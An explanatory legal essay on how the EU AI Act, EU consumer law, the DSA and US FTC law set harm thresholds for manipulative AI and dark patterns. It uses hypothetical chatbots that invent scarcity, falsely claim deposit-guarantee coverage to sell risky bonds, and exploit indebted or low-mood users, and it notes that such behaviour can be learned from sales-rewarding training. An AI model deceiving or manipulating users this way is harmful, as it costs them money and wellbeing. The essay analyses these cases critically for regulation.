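# Harm thresholds in the law on manipulative AI and dark patterns

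## What manipulation law regulates, and where a harm threshold enters

Manipulation law is a loose name for the rules that limit how businesses, and the software they run, may influence people's choices. In the European Union, these rules are spread across consumer law, the regulation of online platforms and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, the federal rules rest mostly on one clause of the Federal Trade Commission Act. These laws differ over the harm threshold, which is the kind and amount of harm that an authority must show, or show to be likely, before a manipulative practice is unlawful. Some set a high threshold, while others have none and require only that the practice interfered with a choice or was likely to.

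Suppose a retailer's website has a chatbot that helps customers find products. A customer asks about a kettle priced at €30, and the chatbot replies that only two are left, though the warehouse holds four hundred. The customer had meant to look at other shops that evening, but she buys the kettle on the spot.

Sellers were faking scarcity long before chatbots existed. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking site that pretends most of a city's hotel rooms have gone, which exploits people's tendency to value things more when they believe they are scarce. This is one of many manipulative tactics. The European Commission found such tactics on more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps, and estimated that they cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils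 Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That averages about €23 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. Some people lose far more, but most single instances probably cost very little.

### Four questions about a kettle

Whether the assistant's reply is unlawful depends on what an authority has to establish, and a legislature can choose among four questions:

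1. Technique: what did the assistant do to influence the customer?
2. Distortion: did that change her decision, or was it likely to?
3. Harm: did she, or anyone else, end up worse off?
4. Gravity: how serious was the harm?

Technique is the easiest to settle here because the stock records contradict the claim in the chat log, and no information about the customer is needed. However, the retailer holds both sets of records, which can make the technique difficult for an outsider to prove.

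Distortion concerns the decision itself. An authority has to compare what the customer did with what she would have done had the assistant given the true number, which no one can observe. If she had already decided to buy the kettle, the false claim did not change her decision. Legislatures mostly avoid this problem by accepting a likely effect instead of requiring proof of an actual one. Under EU consumer law, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an authority need only show that a practice is likely to influence the decision of an average consumer, a reasonably informed, observant and circumspect person. It does not have to establish what this particular customer would have done.

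A distorted decision can still turn out well. Suppose an assistant rushes a customer into buying a €30 kettle. If the kettle is good, no other shop sells it for less, and she is still pleased with it a year later, she has lost nothing. But if a nearby shop had sold the same kettle for €25, the purchase would have harmed her by leaving her €5 worse off.

Ruohonen and colleagues mention emotional distress, privacy violations and the loss of autonomy and control among the non-material harms of manipulative design. Including loss of control makes a statute harder to draft. If losing control over a decision is itself a harm, then every distorted decision is harmful, and requiring harm adds nothing to requiring distortion. A harm threshold adds a separate requirement only when it refers to some further consequence, such as damage to the person's health or finances.

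A harm threshold also requires deciding how large a loss must be and whose loss to measure. False urgency that costs a customer €5 does a small harm, but the same tactic used to sell a loan could cost a borrower thousands. A retailer that overcharges a million customers by €5 each takes €5 million in total, even though each customer's loss is small.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and dark patterns

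Any rule about technique needs a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Persuasion is influence through reasons, accurate information or an open appeal that the person can weigh and turn down. The shopping assistant persuades if it truthfully says that the €30 kettle has a five-year guarantee and the €20 kettle has a six-month one.

Deception means causing a false belief or keeping someone from a true one. Inventing a shortage is one example, but true statements can also deceive. A shop can truthfully say "only two left in this colour" and still leave the customer thinking that kettles are running out.

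Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it, usually by exploiting a bias, an emotion or a weak moment. It often involves deception but does not have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them goods at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Such a system could do this without misstating any price.

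A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. The term dates from 2010, when it was used to warn about tricks in online marketplaces. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the example of a mailing list that people can leave only by clicking a button marked "I don't like good deals". The design is fairly easy to separate from the message on a website, but harder with a chatbot because the conversation is the interface.

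The border between persuasion and manipulation is contested, and the European Commission tries to draw it in its guidelines on the AI Act's bans. The guidelines are the Commission's own reading of the bans and do not bind the courts. The Commission distinguishes the two by method and purpose. Manipulation mostly relies on covert techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, while persuasion is transparent and leaves people able to evaluate what they are told. Manipulation also often benefits the manipulator at the expense of the other person's autonomy and well-being, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both. Consent can matter too. In the Commission's view, an app that teaches a language through subliminal cues, which are too faint or brief for the learner to notice, is not manipulative if it operates openly and users freely agree to it.

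The contrast is useful, but it depends heavily on the words "mostly" and "often". Secrecy cannot be essential, since the Commission accepts that the AI Act also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them and still cannot resist it. Ruohonen and colleagues likewise cite surveys in which many people know that websites and algorithms are manipulating them, and are wary of relying on consent because people often do not understand what they are agreeing to. The appeal to well-being raises a different problem, since it makes the outcome part of the definition. The kettle buyer who got the best price in town was deceived, even though her interests happened to coincide with the retailer's.

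Ruohonen and colleagues define both deception and manipulation as intentional, but the European Commission does not require that any human intended the manipulation. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training that rewards responses people rate highly. This difference could decide the shopping assistant's case. Perhaps nobody at the retailer told it to invent shortages, and it learned to do so because its developers trained it to complete sales and the claim worked. The Commission does allow an exception for incidental behaviour, provided the company supplying the system took suitable precautions against significant harm.

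### The legal instruments

The AI Act contains two relevant bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bind providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) is the EU's general law on unfair selling. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans dark patterns on online platforms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

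The newest text, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA), is only a proposal, published on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the UCPD, carry over its core rules and add new ones on dark patterns and addictive design. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council still have to agree on it, and may change it.

The table shows which of the four questions an authority must answer under each instrument. "Blacklisted" practices are those the law lists as unlawful in all circumstances, with no need to prove their effect in the particular case.

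| Instrument | Who must comply | Questions to answer | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Technique, distortion, harm and gravity | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes; the ban has applied since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Exploitation of a listed vulnerability (as the technique), distortion, harm and gravity | Same as Article 5(1)(a) | Yes; the ban has applied since February 2025 |
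| UCPD | Traders targeting EU consumers | Technique and distortion; technique alone if blacklisted | Set nationally; in coordinated cross-border cases the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Yes |
| DSA, Article 25 | Providers of online platforms | Technique (deceiving or manipulating), or distortion by other means | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Yes |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses in US commerce | For unfairness, harm and gravity; for deception, technique and likely effect on the choice | Generally no fine for a first breach; over $50,000 per violation of an existing FTC order or rule | Yes |
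| DFA, Article 10 | Traders targeting EU consumers, wherever they are based | Technique (deceiving or manipulating), or distortion by other means; technique alone if blacklisted | 6% of worldwide annual turnover where the Commission acts itself; national fines as under the UCPD | No; proposal only |

The DSA's maximum fine is 6% of turnover, as Antena 3 reports in *Gata cu abonamentele imposibil de anulat*. The DFA would set the same maximum, but the Commission could use its new power only in the largest cases. According to National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*, these are infringements by large companies that harm, or are likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would continue to handle all smaller cases. In coordinated cross-border cases, their maximum fine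 would still have to be at least 4%, or €2 million where turnover data are missing, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Of the rules in the table, only the AI Act's two bans and the unfairness half of section 5 make harm a condition. The European Commission acknowledges this difference within EU law in its guidelines, which describe the AI Act's threshold of significant harm as "not present in consumer protection law". In the same guidelines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because breaches of Article 5 carry the heaviest penalties in the Act.

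In another respect, the AI Act is broader than consumer law: it protects people whether or not they are buying something, and it covers harm to health as well as to finances. If an AI system influences a person's opinions or habits outside any commercial dealing, and not through an online platform, the AI Act may be the only EU instrument in the table that applies, though it also has the most conditions to meet.

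In commerce the instruments overlap, and a single practice can breach several at once, but they differ in how much an authority has to establish. The DFA's proposed blacklist includes false claims about a product's availability, like the one about the kettle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that an authority would not need to show that such a claim was liable to influence anyone. The authority would only have to establish that the technique was used. Under the AI Act it would also have to consider the claim's effects, including the gravity of any harm, and the kettle claim is unlikely to involve significant harm.

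### When little depends on the choice

The kettle is still an easy case in one way, because the assistant's claim was false. Suppose instead that the customer wants tea. Two brands cost the same and taste about equally good, and the assistant has learned from her past orders that she tends to choose whichever brand it describes last and most warmly. It uses this to sell her the brand that earns the retailer a few cents more. Everything it tells her is true, she loses no money, and she likes the tea.

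This is low-stakes steering, meaning influence over a choice whose outcome matters little or not at all to the person choosing. The outcome may matter a great deal to the business, which collects those few cents on every order from every customer. Such steering also happens outside shops. An AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations, may influence only whether someone stays for another ten minutes before going to bed. That trivial amount of time may become significant if it is repeated every night for a year.

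What a system may do to people's low-stakes choices depends on the purpose of these laws. If they are meant to prevent loss, a regulator has no reason to act in the tea example. If they are meant to protect people's control over their own decisions, a regulator might have a reason, and the stakes would matter much less.

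## Significant harm in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulation by an AI system only when it meets all three of the following conditions. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of material distortion, meaning that it impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision enough to change what they decide. The distorted decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group.

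The Act leaves most of these terms undefined, so the main guide to them is the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines that July. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions July only as the month when the guidelines became available in all the EU's official languages. BioDiritto's summary of the adopted version gives the same conditions as the draft, and neither source reports a substantive change.

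Suppose a chatbot on a broker's website advises customers on investments. A 45-year-old woman asks it where to put her savings of €20,000, and it recommends a property developer's bond that pays 9% a year. It falsely tells her that the state deposit guarantee covers the bond and that the offer closes at midnight. She invests everything that evening. Nine months later the developer goes bankrupt, and she gets €6,000 back.

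### From the technique to the decision

A system needs to use only one of the three kinds of technique. The broker's chatbot uses no subliminal cues. Its midnight deadline might be purposefully manipulative. The European Commission uses that term for techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The false claim about the deposit guarantee is clearly deceptive.

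The broker could reply that its chatbot made a mistake. Language models sometimes produce unintended falsehoods, called hallucinations, and the European Commission accepts that a system which does this incidentally may not be using a deceptive technique. This applies particularly when the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in suitable safeguards, and the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health or elections. The Commission's examples of sensitive matters do not include investment advice, though it plausibly belongs among them. The chat logs would probably show whether the falsehood was incidental. A false claim that appears in one conversation in ten thousand looks like an accident, but if it appears whenever a customer hesitates, the chatbot has probably learned to make it because it helps sell bonds.

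An authority does not need evidence of anyone's motives, because either an objective or an effect is enough. The objective can be the system's own, and it can differ from the purpose that the provider advertises. For example, a provider may market a chatbot as a tool for financial education even though the chatbot's objective is to sell bonds to people who misunderstand them.

The European Commission takes "appreciably" impairing someone's ability to decide to mean reducing it substantially, so a slight influence does not count. It says an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Taken literally, the last requirement is very demanding, since hardly anyone who talks to a sales chatbot knows how it affects them. The bond buyer's case does not depend on that requirement, because she did not know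 that she could lose her money, which is about the most important thing to know about a bond.

The European Commission, following consumer law, says authorities should normally judge a system's effect on the average member of the group it targets. They may consider a particular individual instead where the average is of little use, for example because the system tailors its messages to each person. The Commission also treats a likely effect as enough, as consumer law does. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) is less clear on this point, because "thereby causing" people to take a decision suggests that the effect has already happened. The EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final, could read the provision more strictly than the Commission does.

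### What counts as significant harm

The European Commission names four main types of harm: physical, psychological, financial and economic. Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury and illness. Psychological harm covers mental health and emotional well-being. The Commission groups financial and economic harm together, with examples such as loss of money, financial exclusion and economic instability. When several types occur together, such as a loss of savings that leads to insomnia, authorities should consider the combined effect. Wider harm to society can add to the harm individuals suffer.

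Deciding when harm is significant is harder. The European Commission defines significant harm as significant adverse impacts on health or on financial and economic interests, which is mostly circular. Its examples are useful for bodily harm, where a serious injury is enough but bruises and temporary discomfort are not. Its example of financial harm under Article 5(1)(a) is a chatbot offering fraudulent products that cause "significant financial harms", but an authority would still have to decide whether the harms were significant. Its discussion of older people under Article 5(1)(b) is a little more specific and mentions significant loss of savings and increased debt, but the Commission never gives a sum in euros.

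Instead, the Commission lists factors for authorities to weigh. One is severity, which they should judge by objective and observable effects. The bond buyer's bank statements, for example, show that she lost €14,000. Another is context, including the person's situation before the harm. The buyer lost 70% of her savings, but a customer with €2 million would hardly notice the same €14,000 loss. Harm that most adults could bear may be significant for a child, an older person or a person with a disability. Lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, whereas short-lived and reversible effects may not, unless they happen often. The case against the broker would be much weaker if it had refunded the buyer within a week. Authorities should also consider how intense the harm is and how many people it affects.

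The European Commission derives these factors by analogy with other EU law, and the two judgments it cites are about nature conservation. One concerned cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, and the other a road across protected limestone in Ireland. In such cases a court considers the damage to a single site, so adding up many small losses of habitat makes sense. Adding up small losses to many separate people is less obviously justified, and this creates a difficulty in the guidelines.

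### Likelihood, foreseeability and cause

An authority can act before anyone is harmed, because harm only has to be reasonably likely. The European Commission does not define this as a percentage, but one of its examples suggests that the harm need not be likely for every user. In the example, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies, in the Commission's view, if one can reasonably expect certain users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm such as a heart attack. By that reasoning, a risk of one in a thousand might be enough for a chatbot with a million users, since about a thousand of them would be harmed. The Commission does not discuss how rare the harm could be before the ban stopped applying.

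According to the European Commission, authorities deciding whether harm is reasonably likely should also ask whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. The Commission recommends explaining what a system can and cannot do, giving users suitable controls, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards. The broker, for example, could have tested the chatbot with questions about deposit guarantees before customers used it. It would also have to follow the EU's rules on selling investments.

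Article 5(1)(a) does not mention these precautions, so it is unclear how they fit into the ban. They are relevant on any reading if they make harm less likely. But suppose the broker tests its chatbot thoroughly, the tests miss the false claim, and customers lose their savings. Since the harm has happened, its likelihood should no longer matter. If the precautions still excuse the broker, the ban is partly a rule against carelessness, and one chatbot could be banned while another that did the same damage is not. The Commission leaves room for this reading, most clearly in its exception for incidental manipulation.

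There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision, and from the decision to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this as a fifth condition, because the Commission lists four but then analyses causation separately. The link is strong in the bond case because the chatbot hid the risk that the buyer could lose her money, and she then lost it in that way. Her case would be harder to prove if she had told a friend beforehand that she would buy the bond whatever the chatbot said.

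Companies are not responsible for harm from outside causes that they could not control or reasonably foresee. The European Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life unknown to the provider. A developer's bankruptcy is reasonably foreseeable, because default is the ordinary risk of buying a bond. On these facts, the broker's chatbot probably meets every condition of Article 5(1)(a).

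### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, so a system could breach it without producing false statements. The Bundesnetzagentur lists such a technique as a condition, but this looks like an error, since its list for Article 5(1)(b) repeats the one for Article 5(1)(a) almost word for word.

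The system must still materially distort someone's behaviour, but an authority does not have to show that it appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision because, according to the European Commission, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. The harm threshold is formally the same in both bans. However, the Commission calls for a precautionary approach to vulnerable groups, because a risk that is acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for them. In practice, this makes the threshold easier to meet.

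Suppose the broker's chatbot identifies customers who are deep in debt and offers them a very risky product when they seem most desperate. The chatbot describes the risks accurately. The European Commission accepts that even temporary over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation, so Article 5(1)(b) could apply if significant losses are reasonably likely.

The three grounds are the only ones. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it, and an authority would have to use Article 5(1)(a) against a system that exploited it. Targeting people by the model of their phone or the size of their city is not enough either, even though these are related to income. But targeting people in financial difficulty in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans does count. A system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does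 not automatically exploit them. But the European Commission would treat it as exploitation if the company knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against them, knew that significant harm was reasonably likely, and failed to correct the system.

When both bans seem to fit the same system, the Commission wants authorities to choose between them by the dominant aspect of the conduct. If the technique would work on anyone, they should apply Article 5(1)(a) and consider the technique's particular effects on vulnerable people. If the system targets one of the listed groups, they should apply Article 5(1)(b).

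### How the wording changed

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was narrower in most respects, though it did not require the harm to be significant.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Connection with behaviour | Used "in order to" distort it | Objective or effect of distorting it |
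| Vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Who may suffer the harm | The person or another person | The same, plus groups in Article 5(1)(a) |
| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Not limited to particular types |
| Gravity of harm | No minimum stated | Significant |
| Likelihood of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely |

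The Future of Privacy Forum traces much of the broadening to the European Parliament, whose amendments led to the new techniques, the reference to groups, the inclusion of financial and economic harm, and the protection of people in difficult social or economic situations. The 2021 wording would not have covered the bond chatbot, because its technique was deceptive rather than subliminal and because the buyer's main loss was financial. The requirement of significant harm, by contrast, narrows the prohibition. A subliminal system that deliberately caused mild anxiety could have fallen under the proposal but would probably fall outside the final Act.

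### Small losses to many people

Suppose instead that the broker's chatbot sells 100,000 customers a useless €20 report by telling them that the law requires one. The broker takes €2 million, and no customer loses more than €20. Whether this is significant harm depends on how one reads paragraphs 91 and 92 of the European Commission's guidelines together. The Commission says in paragraph 91 that the effects on individuals should "always" be "material and significant in each case", and in paragraph 92 that the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant.

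One way to reconcile them is to read paragraph 91 as setting a minimum, so that each person's loss must be significant before the number of victims counts. This reading takes "always" literally and fits the Commission's view that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. But it makes the number of victims almost irrelevant, because one victim with a significant loss is enough to meet the condition, and any others can affect only the size of the fine.

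Another possibility is to assess the group's total loss. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) gives this some support, because it refers to significant harm to a person, another person or a "group of persons". The reference to groups would add little if each member had to suffer significant harm. The drafting history gives limited support, because according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the legislators added groups to prevent discriminatory effects, which is a different concern from small financial losses spread across many people.

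The two paragraphs probably fit best with a middle reading, in which the number of victims could make the harm significant when each person's loss is borderline, say several hundred euros for someone on a modest income, but not when each loss is trivial. The €20 report would then fall outside the ban, although consumer law would still apply to it. The Court of Justice could still decide that €2 million taken from a group is significant harm to that group. That argument is weaker under Article 5(1)(b), which does not mention harm to groups, although the European Commission wants authorities to consider such harm there too.

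### Harm that builds up over time

Losses can also add up for one person. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), their analysis of the original proposal, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to cross a legal threshold. Suppose the broker's chatbot persuades a customer to make one pointless trade a week, each with a commission of €15. No single trade does significant harm, but after three years she has paid €2,340.

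The final Act largely resolves the objection legally. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". A recital cannot add a rule that the article lacks, but it can guide the reading of a vague term such as "significant harm". Recital 29 mentions accumulated harms when discussing exploited vulnerabilities, the subject of Article 5(1)(b), but the European Commission also lists cumulative effects among the factors for Article 5(1)(a). It notes that psychological harm in particular may build up before anyone notices it. An authority could therefore count the customer's 156 commissions together.

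Joshua Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers accumulated harm but doubts that it will prevent the harm that long-running conversations with chatbots can do. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over weeks, months or years. This is harder to prove because moods don't leave a record that an authority can add up, as commissions do. No single message would stand out as the cause, and the company could blame other events from the same period, such as the loss of a job or the end of a relationship.

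Evidence about many users could help to show that a system causes harm. Companies often give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users to see which performs better. If 3% of a million users develop depression with one version of a chatbot, against 2% of a similar group with another, the first version has caused about 10,000 extra cases. Nobody can tell which of the 30,000 depressed users would otherwise have been well, but an authority may not need to know. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, and each extra case is serious enough to satisfy paragraph 91. The European Commission allows authorities to use scientific methods and information about a system's real-life effects when they assess whether the system distorts behaviour, and similar evidence could show harm. Authorities may struggle to get this evidence, because the company usually holds the data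 and may never have measured its users' mental health.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

Authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had yet announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under it. This may be partly because member states were still deciding which bodies would enforce it. Ireland, for example, published a bill in February 2026 that would divide enforcement among several bodies and make the Central Bank responsible for the financial services it regulates. If the bond seller were an Irish broker, the Central Bank would probably handle the case. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, even if they weren't the victim.

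The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act and changed some of these responsibilities. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and similar powers over AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would usually supervise a chatbot that a major AI laboratory builds on its own model. National authorities would still supervise a broker that uses another company's chatbot.

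The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend or postpone the existing bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council explain the change by referring to the Act's existing duty to keep Article 5 under review and to the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024.

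The new bans work differently from the two on manipulation. According to the recitals, a provider breaks the rule by supplying a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals give harm to victims as a reason for the bans, but they do not require an authority to prove significant harm in each case.

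## Distorted purchasing decisions in EU consumer law

A broker that sells 100,000 customers a useless €20 report would probably escape the AI Act's ban, but it would have little defence under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. An authority applying the directive has to show that the practice changed a consumer's decision about a product, or was likely to, but does not have to show that anyone lost money. The European Commission draws this contrast with the AI Act in paragraph 136 of its guidelines.

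Under the general clause in Article 5(2), the directive's broadest rule, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. The trader must fall short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect in line with honest market practice or good faith. The practice must also materially distort, or be likely to materially distort, the average consumer's behaviour. More specific rules cover misleading and aggressive practices, which the directive's preamble describes as by far the most common kinds.

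| Rule | What the trader does | Actual or likely effect on the average consumer |
|---|---|---|
| General clause, Article 5(2) | Falls short of professional diligence | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and so changes a transactional decision |
| Misleading actions, Article 6 | Gives false information or otherwise deceives, for example about price or availability | Changes a transactional decision |
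| Misleading omissions, Article 7 | Leaves out or obscures important information | Changes a transactional decision |
| Aggressive practices, Articles 8 and 9 | Uses harassment, coercion or undue influence | Significantly impairs freedom of choice, and so changes a transactional decision |

Loss does not appear in the table, even though Article 1 describes the directive's target as practices "harming consumers' economic interests". The legislators seem to have assumed that people who decide on false information or under pressure tend to buy worse products or pay too much. Recital 14 suggests the same assumption, since it describes an informed choice as "thus efficient". The assumption is usually right, but the rules apply even when it is wrong, as it was for the customer whose kettle turned out to be the cheapest in town.

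Article 11 follows the same approach to enforcement. Courts or authorities must be able to stop an unfair practice, or prohibit one that is about to start, without proof of actual loss or of the trader's negligence or intent to mislead.

### A trip to the supermarket

A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or exercise a contractual right over it. Deciding not to act also counts. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has read this definition broadly since a case about a laptop.

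In March 2008, a leaflet for a chain of Italian supermarkets advertised a laptop at a promotional price. A man who went to the chain's Trento supermarket during the promotion found that the laptop was unavailable and complained to the Italian competition authority. The authority fined the company that ran the supermarket and the company that had launched the promotion. Both appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether false information is enough for a breach or must also be likely to influence a decision. The Italian and German versions of Article 6 seemed to differ from the English and French ones on this point.

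In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU held that false information makes a commercial practice misleading only if it is also likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. This gives traders some protection. For example, a shop that claims to have forty kettles left when it has fifty has made a false statement about availability, but hardly anyone would shop differently because of it.

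The judgment also makes it easier for an authority to identify a decision that the trader distorted. The CJEU held that a transactional decision includes any decision directly related to whether to buy, in particular the decision to enter a shop. The man in Trento, whose only loss seems to have been a wasted trip, did not have to buy anything for the leaflet to have influenced a transactional decision.

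The European Commission adopted new guidance on the directive in December 2021, replacing a 2016 document. The Commission says the guidance covers data-driven personalisation and dark patterns. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *European Commission issues updated guidance* that the Commission regards any consumer decision about a purchase as transactional. On that view, clicking on an advertisement to visit a shop's website probably counts in the same way as walking into the shop.

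### One customer and 5,243 forints

The CJEU's *UPC Magyarország* (2015) shows how small a breach can be. In 2010 Mr Szabó, who wanted to leave the Hungarian cable television company UPC, asked which period his latest annual invoice covered. UPC told him that it ran until 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January, and someone had apparently typed a 2 instead of a 1.

Szabó asked UPC to end his contract on 10 February, so that he would leave on the last day he had paid for. UPC ended the service on 14 February and asked him for another 5,243 forints, about €19 at the time. He complained that he had to pay two providers for the same period, though he could not receive television from both at once.

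The consumer authority in Budapest fined UPC 25,000 forints, roughly €90, but a court set the fine aside. The court considered that UPC had made an isolated clerical error about one customer without intending to mislead him, and that he could have found the correct date elsewhere. On appeal, Hungary's supreme court asked the CJEU whether giving false information to a single consumer could be a commercial practice.

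The CJEU held that it could, and rejected each of these defences. The directive sets no minimum number of incidents or victims, and a consumer would find it extremely difficult to prove that a company had harmed other people too. It was irrelevant that UPC had not intended to mislead, that Szabó could have checked the date, and that his extra cost was small. Since Article 6 is meant to prevent unfair practices, it is enough that wrong information could adversely influence a consumer's decision. The authority did not have to prove a separate lapse in professional diligence, because a practice that meets the conditions of Article 6 is already unfair.

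This rule is strict for retailers that use chatbots. Under the AI Act, the European Commission would make allowances for a system that produces falsehoods only incidentally, but after the judgment against UPC, a retailer probably cannot rely on a similar allowance in consumer law. If its chatbot invents a returns deadline in a single conversation, and the average customer would act on it, the retailer has probably committed a misleading practice.

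Harm becomes relevant when an authority sets the penalty, which must be proportionate. The CJEU accepted that national law could take account of how often a practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did. It left the Hungarian court to decide what consequences UPC should face. A €19 mistake can therefore be unlawful but warrant only a small penalty.

Recital 6 of the directive appears more forgiving. It says the directive protects consumers from the consequences of unfair practices where these are "material", but recognises that the impact may sometimes be "negligible". A company could read this as an exemption for trivial losses. The judges in Szabó's case quoted another part of recital 6 but not this sentence, and did not explain how it fits with their decision.

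The recital makes better sense if "impact" means impact on people's decisions. Overstating a shortage by ten kettles has a negligible impact. UPC's mistake had a material one because it determined the day Szabó left, even though it cost him little. A company that relied on the recital to excuse a small loss would probably lose. The recital may be more useful as an argument for a lower fine, or as a reason for an authority with few staff to pursue larger cases first.

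### The average consumer and cognitive bias

The directive's tests refer to a hypothetical average consumer, not to a real person such as Szabó. National courts use their own judgement to decide how this consumer would react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. A practice that would affect only someone unusually naive is not unfair by this standard.

As under the AI Act, the test changes when a trader targets a particular group, so courts would judge an advertisement aimed at ten-year-olds by its likely effect on the average ten-year-old. Article 5(3) also protects some groups that the trader did not target. It covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, provided that the trader could reasonably have foreseen that effect. The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities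 includes a person's social or economic situation but leaves out credulity.

Many scholars have criticised the average consumer standard as unrealistic, because behavioural research shows that competent people make predictable errors. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) analyses the case in which the CJEU considered this criticism in November 2024. The Italian bank Compass Banca offered customers a personal loan and, at the same time, insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the competition authority found that many saw the two contracts as a single offer. It attributed this to "framing", the way a choice's presentation influences the decision.

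The authority wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures. Compass Banca considered this disproportionate and proposed other changes, which the authority rejected as insufficient. In 2019 the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice, noting that people who apply for loans often need money quickly. The Council of State later asked the CJEU whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect research on the limits of human rationality.

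The CJEU kept the existing definition of the average consumer and held that it already allows for cognitive biases. The Advocate General, who advises the court, pointed out that consumers would not need protection from distorted decisions if they always acted rationally. However, as Hinrichs and De Hert explain, a practice is not unfair merely because it might trigger a bias. An authority must have "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

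The judges also declined to treat the bank's sales method as unfair in all circumstances. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the rulings, offering a loan and unrelated insurance together does not in itself put pressure on the customer, even if there is no waiting period and the offer is likely to create a framing bias. An authority can still impose a waiting period after establishing that a trader's practice is unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

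The requirement to establish distortion is probably consistent with Szabó's case, in which a likely effect was enough, because the evidence differs. When a trader gives a departing customer the wrong termination date in writing, the effect on the customer is fairly obvious. When everything the trader says is true, an authority needs some other reason to believe that the presentation changed what people did.

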